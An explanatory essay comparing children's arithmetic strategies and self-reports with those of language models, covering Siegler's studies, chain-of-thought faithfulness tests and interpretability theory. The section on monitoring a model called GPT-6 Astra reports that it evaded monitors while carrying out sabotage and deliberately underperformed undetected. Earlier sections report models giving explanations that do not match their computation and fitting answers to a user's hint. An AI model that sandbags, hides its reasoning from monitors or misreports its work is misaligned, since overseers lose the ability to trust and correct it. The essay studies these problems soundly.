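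A chain of thought resembles counting because it can be longer for a harder sum, whereas a direct answer takes the same number of layers for every sum. The model reads each token it has written before it produces the next, so it can add 6 and 9, write down the carry and use it in the next column. It still uses its circuits for small sums at each step, much as a child who counts still has to remember which number comes after 7. With a calculator, the model only has to copy the numbers correctly and report the result, and the calculator's program explains how the numbers are added.

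A child counts when she can't recall an answer she trusts, but a model may write out its steps for other reasons, such as a user's request or training that rewarded worked solutions on all kinds of problems. To test whether a model chooses methods as children do, an experimenter could first make it answer a range of sums directly, record how often it gets each one right, and then let it use any method. If it writes steps or calls the calculator mainly on the sums it tends to get wrong when answering directly, its choices are adaptive in Siegler's sense. If it does so equally often on 3+6 and 3447+2556, it has several methods but doesn't match them to the problem.

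In Siegler's account, working out a sum by counting makes a child more likely to recall the answer later. Even an adaptive model would lack this link. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so working out a sum in one conversation doesn't make it more likely to recall the answer in a later one, unless its developers train it further on such solutions.

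## What children and language models say about their own methods

The easiest way to find out how someone added 3 and 6 is to ask her. Groen refused to ask his first graders because he thought the question might change what they did. Siegler asked, and based much of his case against the min model on the replies. Language models also generate answers to such questions, usually fluent ones. The value of these answers as evidence depends on how people and models come up with them.

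### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists should treat what people say about their thinking as behaviour for a theory to explain, like a response time or an eye movement. They did not assume that these reports are accurate. To judge a report, a psychologist needs a theory of how the person produced it.

Their own theory was that people can report what they have been attending to. A child who thinks "6, 7, 8, 9" has those words in mind as she counts, so she can say them aloud at the time or repeat them just afterwards. If the experimenter asks how she did the sums only after she has done forty, she has to piece together a general answer from what she remembers. She also has to guess when asked about something she never attended to, such as which finger she raised first or why she chose to count.

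The theory also predicts when asking her how she adds will change her method. Saying the numbers she is already thinking should make little difference. Asking for reasons, or for details she would normally ignore, gives her something extra to do while she adds, so Groen's worry applies more to those questions.

Ericsson and Simon also thought that specific replies were better evidence than vague ones. Someone who says "yes" when asked whether she broke a problem into smaller goals may be agreeing without remembering anything. If she names particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence about how she solved it, her answer is hard to explain unless she remembers them. Similarly, "I counted" is weaker evidence than "I said 6, and then 7, 8, 9".

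People can report less about a process once practice has made it automatic, because they notice few of its intermediate steps. This makes adults' arithmetic harder to study than children's. An adult who says she "just knew" that 3+2 is 5 may have counted too fast to notice.

### What people get wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who are asked why they did something pick a cause that seems plausible. They are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but even then they have not observed it producing their behaviour.

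Much of the evidence came from other psychologists' experiments. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those told only about the experimenter's curiosity learned better the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had a free choice moved towards the view in the essay, but said that they had already held their new opinion a week earlier.

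Nisbett and Wilson's doubts extended to the question "How did you solve this problem?" But the experiments they discussed were about causes and changes of opinion, and a six-year-old counting on her fingers is in a better position to describe her steps than adults are to say why a shock bothers them less. Ericsson and Simon made a similar reply, tracing the inaccurate reports to questions about things people had never attended to, so that people had to infer an answer.

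Both sides accept that people are sometimes right about their own methods, but they disagree about why. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, a child who correctly says that she counted up from 6 has applied a sensible general idea of how people add. A child who did this would give much the same reply after every sum, but the children in Siegler's 1987 study gave different replies from trial to trial, and their solution times varied with their replies.

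At least some of what children say about counting probably comes from remembering it. On the trials where they reported the min strategy, their times rose regularly with the smaller number. A defender of Nisbett and Wilson could say that the children noticed how long they had taken and said "I just knew it" after the quick answers. That would explain how their reports separated quick trials from slow ones, but it would not easily explain the regular rise in times on the min trials.

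### Reports that follow the instructions

Kirk and Ashcraft found in *Telling Stories* (2001) that instructions could bias which strategies adults reported using in arithmetic. This can happen in two ways. An adult who has just heard that most people recall their answers may count as usual and then say she recalled the answer. Or she may try harder to recall it, in which case her method has changed and her report is accurate.

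Solution times can help show whether instructions have changed how a person solves problems or only what she reports. Suppose an adult normally takes a second longer over 9+7 than over 2+1 and says that she recalls the answer to 9+7 on 40% of trials. After new instructions, she says so on 80%. If the one-second gap has shrunk, she may well be recalling the answer more often, but if it is unchanged, probably only her reports have changed.

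In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems, with instructions to be fast or to be accurate, and asked half of them to report their methods. The experimenters' requests most influenced the adults who were less fluent at arithmetic. Young children are even less fluent, so Groen had some reason to be cautious.

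Children's reports of their own methods are generally reliable. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 pupils at Dutch primary schools solved simple multiplication problems and explained their methods afterwards. Their explanations largely fitted the known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors for each strategy. Because this agreement is across many problems, reports on particular problems can still be wrong, and such mistakes seem to be most common when a child is changing her method.

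### Using a shortcut before reporting it

Siegler and Jenkins watched children discover the min strategy, which is to count up from the larger number. Some children who had audibly begun at the larger number said, straight after the sum, that they had counted from one, so asking immediately doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Ericsson and Simon could say that these children had not attended to where they started, while Nisbett and Wilson could say that the children described how they believed they added, and that this belief had been correct until then.

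In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) designed an experiment to detect such mismatches, using problems like 18+16−16. A child who cancels the 16s answers much faster than one who does the arithmetic, even if she doesn't mention the shortcut. Each trial therefore provided two separate pieces of evidence, the child's explanation and her solution time.

By Siegler's account, he and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. In four of these sessions, one group got 20 problems in which numbers cancelled. The other group got 10 of those and 10 in which nothing cancelled, such as 18+16−7. Siegler and Stern sorted trials into the main categories below, with further categories for children who switched methods partway through.

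| Solution time | Signs of calculating | What the child said | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Yes | She added and subtracted | Computation |
| 4 seconds or less | None | She added and subtracted | Unconscious shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less | None | She did not add or subtract | Shortcut |

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. In the group whose problems always cancelled, children used it without reporting it 80% of the time in the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of the time in the whole experiment.

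Solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported shortcut, and less than 3 seconds on the shortcut trial. Part of that drop follows from the definition, because a trial counted as an unreported shortcut only if it took 4 seconds or less. But a second grader can hardly add 16 to 18 and then subtract 16 in 3 seconds, so the children had not done the arithmetic they described.

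These children also had the words to describe the shortcut, since 80% of them reported it within five trials of first using it. But being able to report it did not ensure that they kept using it. In the session a week later, fewer than 35% of the children in the group with only cancelling problems used it on each of the first four trials. By the end of that session, more than 90% did.

It is less certain that the children were unaware of the shortcut than that they used it. A child who thinks the experimenter wants her to add may say that she did, even if she noticed the matching numbers. Siegler and Stern had predicted that a child can use a strategy before it is active enough for her to describe, and that practising it on every problem would shorten the delay between using it and describing it. The delay was shorter in the group whose problems could all be solved with the shortcut. But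 a child who meets 20 such problems in a row might also get over any reluctance to admit to the shortcut sooner.

SCADS\*, the program that Siegler and Araya built to reproduce these results, multiplies the number of times it has used a strategy by the average time the strategy takes. It can report the strategy only if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, the arithmetic takes 12 seconds and the shortcut takes 3. The arithmetic scores 12 on its first use, so the program can report it immediately. The shortcut scores 3 on its first use, and the program can't report it until the fourth, when it scores 12.

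In 50 runs, SCADS\* used the shortcut without reporting it on 7% of trials overall, and on 60% of the trials when counting only the three before the first reported use in each run. The children's pattern was similar. But the rule already makes quick strategies harder to report, so the delay in the simulation is weak evidence that children's minds follow the same rule.

### Claude's account of 36+59

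When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95 for 36+59, it described carrying the 1, but neither of the two paths in the trace included that step. The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped to produce the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this may be because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic in one pass without such a guide. This is plausible because the model is trained to predict text. In text written by people, the answer to "How did you get that?" after a two-digit sum will often describe carrying, so training makes the model more likely to describe carrying too. The model can predict the 95 after "36+59=" with any computation that produces 95. This training never compares the explanation with the activations behind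 the answer, so it favours an explanation that fits how people add even if the model adds differently.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain their own behaviour fits this case rather well, since Haiku gave a plausible account of how someone might add. Forgetting doesn't explain the mistake, because a language model can still use its activations from earlier in a conversation when it writes later parts. Information about how Haiku added may therefore have been available, but training did little to encourage using it in an explanation.

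Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, so Haiku might also compute a carry outside the traced part. But the two traced paths are enough to reach 95 without a carry.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model may actually use the steps in it. Anthropic found examples where it did and examples where it didn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, it wrote out its steps while features for the square root of 64 were active. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the trace of its internal activity showed no sign of one.

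In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed the cosine to fit. In the square root problem, it found that the square root of 64 was 8 whatever answer they suggested.

Tracing takes hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so researchers use a quicker test to study more answers. They give a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor prefers option C. If the model chooses C only when given the hint, the hint probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

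Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which means that its training encourages it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found a rate of 74.8%. It suggests that the rate may have been higher because of more explicit hints, changes to the model in the meantime, and a broader definition of mentioning a hint.

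The percentages could depend heavily on the definition. For example, a chain of thought might argue for C at length and add that the professor agrees. This mentions the hint but doesn't admit that the hint decided the answer. We should therefore be wary of treating either percentage as a fixed property of the model. Even at the higher percentage, about a quarter of the influenced answers don't mention the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, so training seems to matter.

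Chance also affects these percentages, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose 45 answers out of 100 change to C when the hint is added, but 5 of those would have changed to C on a second run without it. A model that mentioned the hint whenever it had an effect would mention it in only 40 of the 45 cases, and would score 89% unless the researchers corrected for chance.

Hint tests are closer to Nisbett and Wilson's experiments than to Siegler's. They show whether a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer, but not whether the model followed the steps written there. A chain of thought could leave out the hint and still describe the arithmetic accurately.

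### When the answer depends on the written steps

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, so any steps it does write may be unnecessary. On a longer sum, the carries it writes may be part of how it computes the answer.

A researcher can test this by changing one of the written steps, as in activation patching but with text. For 3447+2556, a model working from the right would write 3 and carry 1, write 0 and carry 1 in each of the next two columns, and then add 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, which makes 6003. Suppose the researcher changes the first carry to 0 and lets the model continue. If the model relies on what is written, it will get 9 in each of the next two columns and 5 in the last, which makes 5993. If it still answers 6003, it has either worked out the sum in some other way or noticed the mistake.

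The test could show that written steps matter without showing that they are complete. A model may still do several things in one pass between written carries, as it does when it adds 7 and 6. But the more it depends on writing, the harder it should be to leave out the important steps.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

AI companies have a practical reason to care whether models describe their methods accurately, because they read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. Researchers call a model monitorable if a reader, usually an automatic one, can detect misbehaviour from what the model does and writes. A model can be monitorable without giving a full account of its process. For example, its chain of thought may leave out most of the computation and still show that it plans to cheat on a test.

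Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI later reported that reasoning models have trouble controlling their chains of thought. It took this as good news, because a model that can't control what it writes can't easily hide anything.

OpenAI's newer results are less encouraging. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast puts this control at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical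 report, which describes significantly lower monitorability for outputs of most lengths.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Deliberate failure is hard to detect because it can look exactly like an honest mistake. Suppose a model gets 5993 for 3447+2556, and its chain of thought leaves out the first carry. To find out whether the error was deliberate, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the model's record on similar sums when it has no reason to fail, or a probe that finds 6003 in its activations.

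OpenAI got most of these results by telling Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do, not how often it would do so unprompted. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense if a model has to write down the steps it needs for harder tasks.

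That protection is weaker the more a model can do without writing. Forkast says that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model can run its activations through the same layers several times. OpenAI's overview does not mention this design, but if Forkast is right, Astra could do more steps between one written token and the next. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking models beyond reading their chains of thought.

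### How far to trust a report that passes a check

A child's or language model's account of its method is good evidence when an independent measure agrees with it. Solution times supported the accounts of Siegler's children, and tracing the computation or editing a carry can support a language model's account. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell whether an account is a memory of the process or a plausible guess.

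Once reports have been checked against solution times and found to match, researchers can use them to settle cases that the times can't. For instance, the invented child's two strategies were equally good for 3+6 but took her different times on 1+6. If her reports on sums like 1+6 regularly match her times, a psychologist has good reason to believe her about 3+6 as well.

Extending trust in this way from one language model to another is riskier. The results for Sol and Astra suggest that a developer can change how a model's chain of thought relates to its answers from one release to the next, so each new model needs its own check. The same model may also need separate checks on easy and hard problems, because it may depend on its written steps only for the hard ones.

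## Whether evidence can single out one process

Solution times, errors, checked reports and interventions can all be evidence against a proposed process, but several other processes may still fit that evidence. If this is always so, nobody can meet the demand that an explanation name the process.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what form mental images take. Some thought that a person who imagines a letter has something like a picture in her head, a grid of filled and empty points. Others thought she has a list of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "two of the letter's lines meet at a right angle". Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone could not decide between these views, because theories with different representations can predict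 the same behaviour if the processes that work on those representations also differ in the right way.

His proof divides a theory into three parts. An encoding process E turns a stimulus into an internal state, a transformation T turns one state into the next, and a decoding process D turns the last state into a response. Now take a recoding f that translates every state into a state of another kind, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates it back. The rival theory uses

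E\* = f∘E, T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, D\* = D∘f⁻¹.

The sign ∘ means "applied after". T\* therefore translates a state back into the original code, applies T and translates the result into the new code. When the three parts run in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

D\*∘T\*∘E\* = D∘f⁻¹∘f∘T∘f⁻¹∘f∘E = D∘T∘E.

The rival gives the same response to every stimulus, and the same holds however many times T applies.

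A child using the min strategy for 3+6 starts at 6 and counts up three. Each state is a pair of numbers, the total so far and the counts left. The child starts at (6, 3), and T adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second until the second reaches zero. The table shows this process and two recodings that replace the first number. The reversed code uses 20 minus the total so far, and the answer-first code uses the total so far plus the counts left.

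| Stage | Min strategy | Reversed code | Answer-first code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 3) | (14, 3) | (9, 3) |
| After one step | (7, 2) | (13, 2) | (9, 2) |
| After two steps | (8, 1) | (12, 1) | (9, 1) |
| After three steps | (9, 0) | (11, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Response | 9 | 20 − 11 = 9 | 9 |

All three systems output "9" after three steps. The reversed code looks like a harmless change of notation, since the system still moves one place at a time towards the answer. The answer-first system is stranger because its encoding process does the addition. It has the 9 before it takes any steps, then counts down from three, which only delays the output.

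Anderson wanted the rival to match solution times as well as answers, so each step of T\* must take exactly as long as the corresponding step of T. Taken literally, T\* does three things where T does one, so the proof has to assume that the rival system can run faster. Anderson added that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He also noted that T\* often has a simpler description than the formula suggests. In the answer-first code, T\* is just "take one from the second number".

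Anderson's example was an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image, and take longer the more it is tilted. An imagery theorist can say that they rotate a mental picture of the letter in small steps. A propositional theorist can say that they have a list of the letter's lines and angles, and change the numbers for its orientation by a small amount at each step. Both accounts predict the same times, and Anderson thought that small, slow changes to a number were no more arbitrary than small, slow rotations.

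### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about representations and does not show that any process can imitate any other. The imitation it guarantees passes through a state matching the original's at every step, so the two are the same process by Buller's definition of strong equivalence. Anderson himself sympathised with people who felt that the distinction between two such models was almost meaningless.

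The answer-first code achieves that agreement too easily. Its states match those of the min strategy one for one, but few psychologists would say that a child who adds instantly and then waits is using the min strategy. Buller's definition therefore needs either some limit on the matching or a closer look at the encoding step, where the answer-first system must already have done the addition and the min strategy has not yet begun it.

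The theorem also requires the new representation to keep every distinction that the old one made, which rules out some rivals. Suppose a child puts up three fingers and then six, and counts them all without remembering which finger belonged to which number. She starts counting from the same state for 3+6 and 4+5, with nine fingers up, whereas the min strategy starts from two different states, (6, 3) and (5, 4). No recoding can turn one state into two, so Anderson's construction cannot make this version of count-all behave like the min strategy, which takes one more count on 4+5 than on 3+6.

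In a footnote, Anderson thought there was probably "considerable indeterminacy" in identifying processes, as there is with representations, though he gave no general proof. His reason was that a theorist can hide a difference between two processes by changing the encoding and decoding around them.

He also allowed that evidence other than behaviour might help:

- Parsimony, the preference for simpler theories, could count against a propositional theory that needed separate laws for words and pictures.
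- Efficiency could count against a theory in which the mind holds back. If people compare complicated pictures as fast as simple ones but slow down on longer verbal material, a theory with one code for both has to say that people don't use their full powers on words. Anderson called this assumption "outrageously inefficient".
- Physiological data could decide the matter if someone could observe the brain working on pictures or propositions.

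Anderson expected little from the first two. They might show that people have more than one code, but not what the codes are like. They also conflicted, since one code is simpler but several specialised codes are more efficient. He thought the available physiological evidence was too indirect. For example, damage to the right half of the brain may impair spatial tasks because pictures are stored there, or because the procedures for spatial tasks are there and work on propositions.

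He did not conclude that psychologists should give up on models. A model can still be wrong even if others make the same predictions, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes the others.

### Two replies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion. One of the five fallacies he listed was the belief that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Real rivals, such as the two addition strategies, often discard different information, and then they make different predictions. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for the data. A theorist who sees the data first can usually build a model that fits them.

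Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, accepted that one can trade changes in a representation against changes in a process, but argued that each trade has a drawback. If a mechanism added to explain one result doesn't help explain others, researchers can dismiss it as ad hoc. Physicists could also change their assumptions about mass and correct for this by changing their assumptions about force, but they would get the right predictions only in a small area and lose generality everywhere else. Pylyshyn thought psychology was no worse off than physics in this respect.

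Pylyshyn supported this with an experiment on mental rotation. People saw a figure and, at a different angle, a shape that might be part of it. If they rotated a mental picture of the whole figure before comparing it with the shape, each extra degree should have added the same amount of time whichever part they were looking for. But the apparent speed of rotation depended on practice, the figure and the comparison, and people were faster when the part was a natural unit of the figure. Pylyshyn concluded that they had worked through the figure piece by piece.

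An imagery theorist could revise the theory so that the whole picture turns faster when the person is about to look for a natural part. If the conditions of Anderson's theorem hold, some revision of this kind must exist, but the theorem doesn't make it plausible. Pylyshyn's result is therefore good evidence against one explicit theory of rotation, but it can't rule out every theory that someone might call an imagery theory. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

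Pylyshyn later added that a claim is not empty just because no one can test it today. He also warned against concluding that the question has no answer merely because there might be a rival account that nobody has formulated, a possibility every science faces.

### Four ways to narrow the field

In practice, psychologists compare a few explicit theories. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* illustrates Dawson's three kinds of evidence about the steps in a process and adds a test of whether a step is basic.

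The most common evidence about which process people use is relative solution times. Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. He considered two processes, which both compare the digit with the list one item at a time. The first stops when it finds a match, and the second always goes to the end. If a comparison takes 40 milliseconds and the list has six digits, the second process needs 240 milliseconds whether or not the digit is there. The first also needs 240 milliseconds when the digit is missing, but only 140 on average when it is present. Its times should therefore rise about half as steeply with the length of the list when the digit is present as when it is missing. Sternberg found that times rose equally steeply for "yes" and "no" answers, which counted against stopping early. The result does not rule out a process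 that compares all the items at once and slows down when there are more of them. Anderson cited work by James Townsend on how hard it is to tell such parallel processes from serial ones.

Errors can also reveal the steps of a process. In an experiment with briefly shown letters, people mistook E for F more often than F for E. A process that collects a letter's features one by one explains this, because if it misses the bottom line of an E, the remaining features are those of an F. A process that compared whole shapes for overall similarity would not obviously produce one mistake more often than the other.

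Intermediate states give the most detailed evidence about a process. Newell and Simon asked a person to think aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The last column, D + D, gives T = 0 with a carry of 1. They drew the solver's progress as a graph of 238 states, including the dead ends, and built a program of 14 rules that accounted for about 80% of the graph. Many programs can solve the puzzle, but few would reach the same dead ends in the same order. This evidence depends on what the person says, so it has all the limits of verbal reports.

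The remaining test is whether a person's beliefs alter the process. People who scan an imagined map from one town to another take longer when the towns are farther apart. Stephen Kosslyn took this as a sign that distance is built into mental images. But his participants had to press a button when they "arrived". When Liam Bannon instead asked for the compass direction from one town to the other, distance no longer affected the response time. If the effect had come from a fixed mechanism of imagery, changing the instructions should not have removed it. The test helps find out whether a step is basic, but new instructions can also lead people to switch strategies, in which case the two results reflect different processes.

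### Whether solution times need the brain

Buller thinks this evidence does less to single out one process than psychologists suppose. The rival theories he considers already give the same outputs as people, including the same mistakes, so errors can't distinguish between them. People's reports of their own thinking are unreliable and don't cover the elementary steps. The remaining evidence is solution times, but a theory that lists steps doesn't specify how long they take.

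The two counting strategies show how a theorist could exploit this. Suppose a child spends 1.2 seconds counting on 3+6 and 0.4 seconds on 8+1, as the min strategy predicts if each count takes 0.4 seconds. The theorist can still claim that she counts everything, by saying that each of her nine counts took about 0.13 seconds on 3+6 and 0.04 seconds on 8+1 because her brain carried out the same step in different ways. Token physicalism, which many philosophers accept, allows this. It holds that every mental state is some state of the brain, but that the same type of mental state may be a different type of brain state each time.

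A critic can reply that the child shows the same difference day after day, and that it would be an odd coincidence if her brain were always quicker on 8+1. Buller agrees that the coincidence is hard to believe. But he argues that we have a reason to expect regular times only if we think each type of mental step corresponds to a type of brain state. He concludes that psychologists have to develop theories of mental steps together with theories of how the brain carries them out. A theorist could still change the pairing of steps and brain states to save a theory, but neuroscience would limit the changes.

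Buller's argument shows that timing evidence needs an assumption about how steps relate to physical events, but not that the assumption has to come from neuroscience. A psychologist can time the same child as she counts from 1 to 9 aloud. If she takes about three seconds, she is very unlikely to make nine silent counts in 0.4 seconds, unless silent counting works quite differently. Buller also grants that times are informative when one problem requires all the steps of another and some more of the same kind, as 3+6 (three counts) does compared with 8+1 (one count). Comparing counting with recall is harder, because the two share few steps.

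### Recall or very fast counting

That harder comparison is central to a dispute about how adults and older children do the smallest sums. Groen and Parkman found that first graders' times rose by about 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, and adults' by about 20. An adult counting at that rate would get through 50 numbers a second, faster than anyone can recite them, even silently. Groen and Parkman thought that adults usually recall the answer and count in only 5% of trials. If adults count at a child's speed in those trials, their average time would rise by 5% of 400 milliseconds per unit, which gives the observed 20.

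Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot reopened the question in *On the Problem-Size Effect in Small Additions* (2013). They timed 91 adults adding numbers from 1 to 4. Most researchers assumed that adults recall the answers to these sums, but response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot thought that differences in the speed of recall could not easily explain this regular pattern, and proposed that adults use a counting procedure that practice has made fast and automatic. This procedure need not involve number words, so the limit on reciting would not apply.

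Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast Automated Counting Procedures in Addition Problem Solving*, tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9. When both numbers were 4 or less, solution times rose in a straight line with the size of the numbers, even on sums that people said they had recalled. Results for the other small sums fitted recall. Uittenhove and colleagues suggested that people solve the smallest sums with a fast counting procedure, which works only on quantities small enough to hold in attention at once. They proposed that people mistake it for memory because it finishes before they notice it. In a companion study of 42 ten-year-olds, Thevenot and colleagues found signs of counting on sums of two different numbers from 2 to 4. More skilled children were faster than less skilled ones but showed the same pattern, which suggests that development speeds up counting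 on these sums without replacing it.

Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell disagreed in *"Compacted" Procedures for Adults' Simple Addition* (2018). They reanalysed the published times for the 12 sums that were the main evidence for counting, which add two different numbers no larger than 4. If people count through both numbers, sums with the same total, such as 4+1 and 3+2, should take equally long. They found clear violations of the counting model's predictions, and no real break in the times where a number exceeded 4. They also showed that Campbell's older model of recall predicted the times very closely. In that model, a sum also activates the answers to similar sums. Larger numbers are harder to tell apart, so their answers compete more and recall takes longer.

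At least three processes can therefore produce a rise in average times: occasional slow counting, fast counting on every trial, and recall that slows down as competition grows. The averages can't distinguish them, but individual response times might. With a slope of 20 milliseconds, sums whose smaller number is 4 take 60 milliseconds longer on average than sums whose smaller number is 1. If adults count on only 5% of trials, the responses on those trials should be 1.2 seconds slower and the rest should not change. If they count quickly every time, nearly all responses should be about 60 milliseconds slower. This comparison would test Groen and Parkman's explanation that adults count occasionally, but it might not separate fast counting from slower recall, because gradual competition in memory could also slow nearly all responses.

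To distinguish fast counting from competition, researchers need situations in which the two explanations predict different results, such as learning a new kind of sum. In the alphabet arithmetic experiments, adults memorised the larger problems first, which agrees with the idea that counting survives longest where it is quickest. But a few weeks of practice with letters is weak evidence about the effects of decades of practice with numbers, and a person can recite the alphabet from C to F without having any fast procedure for quantities. The evidence does not yet decisively favour either explanation.

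### When every state is visible

Anderson's main exception was physiological data, and he doubted that anyone would soon observe a mental representation directly. Researchers can observe a neural network's states directly, so they need not infer them from response times and errors. Even so, two studies from 2025 found that more than one account of the process can pass the usual tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether those tests pick out a single explanation. They used small networks that computed simple logical functions, so they could list every candidate explanation. One function was "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is also the last digit of the sum when two one-digit binary numbers are added, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary.

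Researchers usually search for the process inside a neural network in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what it does. Others begin with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. When both methods were tested, neither gave a unique result. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had many interpretations, several algorithms fitted the network, and a single algorithm matched several different parts of it.

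A hand-made network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. One of its units is on if at least one of the two inputs is 1, and another is on if both are.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last step could be "answer 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off", or "answer 1 if the two units differ". Both rules fit every row. They disagree only when the second unit is on and the first is off, which never happens on a real input, because the second unit is on only when both inputs are 1, and the first is on whenever at least one is. A researcher can force the units into that state and see which rule the network follows, but the difference may not matter to an explanation of how the network behaves on real inputs.

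Researchers can list every candidate only for tiny networks and simple functions. A function with four possible inputs provides few tests of an explanation, while adding two numbers up to 99 provides 10,000. But a large network also has far more possible circuits, and researchers can't list them all to check whether a rival fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it allows people to predict and control a network, but researchers who do need a unique explanation will have to set stricter criteria.

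### Mappings that can fit anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues reached a more general result about causal abstraction, a formal account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If she changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change to the activations, the network's answer should match the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that gives the same answers.

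For example, suppose someone claims that a network picks out the larger number, as in the min strategy, and tests this by changing that number from 5 to 6 partway through 3+5. The answer should become 9. A flexible enough mapping can identify the activations as those for 3+5 and label them "larger number 5, smaller number 3". After the change to 6, it can translate the new pair into the network's activations for 3+6, and the network then answers 9. The test succeeds even if the network never compares the two numbers, because the mapping does the comparison.

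This works only if different inputs produce different activations at the layer, so that the mapping can tell them apart. The theorem assumes this at every layer, and also that each layer can still lead to every possible answer. The first assumption often holds, at least if one counts tiny differences in the activations, so the theorem, which is about exact numbers, may exaggerate what a mapping could do in a noisy network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried it in practice. They trained flexible mappings to match language models to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The models had random weights and could not do this task, but the mappings still passed the intervention test 100% of the time. The test therefore can't have been detecting a process that the models had learned.

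Anderson's theorem and this one both allow the translation between two sets of states to do the computation. The answer-first code fits the min strategy because its encoding does the addition, and an unrestricted mapping fits an algorithm to a network because the mapping carries out the algorithm's computation. A match between the states is therefore little evidence of a shared process until we know how much of the computation the translation does.

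### Limits on the mapping

Most researchers restrict their mappings, usually to linear ones, which can stretch, rotate and add activations but cannot treat each input as a special case. They assume that networks store information in a form that a linear mapping can extract. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumption is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. For more flexible mappings, there is no agreed principle for deciding how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

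For addition, even a linear mapping may be too permissive. The answer-first code is linear, since it only adds the two numbers in each state. If a layer holds 3 and 6 as separate quantities, a linear mapping can add them, making the layer appear to contain a 9. Changing the 9 to an 8 through that mapping, while keeping the 3 fixed, changes the 6 to a 5, and the network then outputs 8. The intervention works even though the network may not have added anything by that layer. A sensible extra rule is that the mapping should not perform the operation it is used to find, just as a functional analysis of addition can't include a step that adds.

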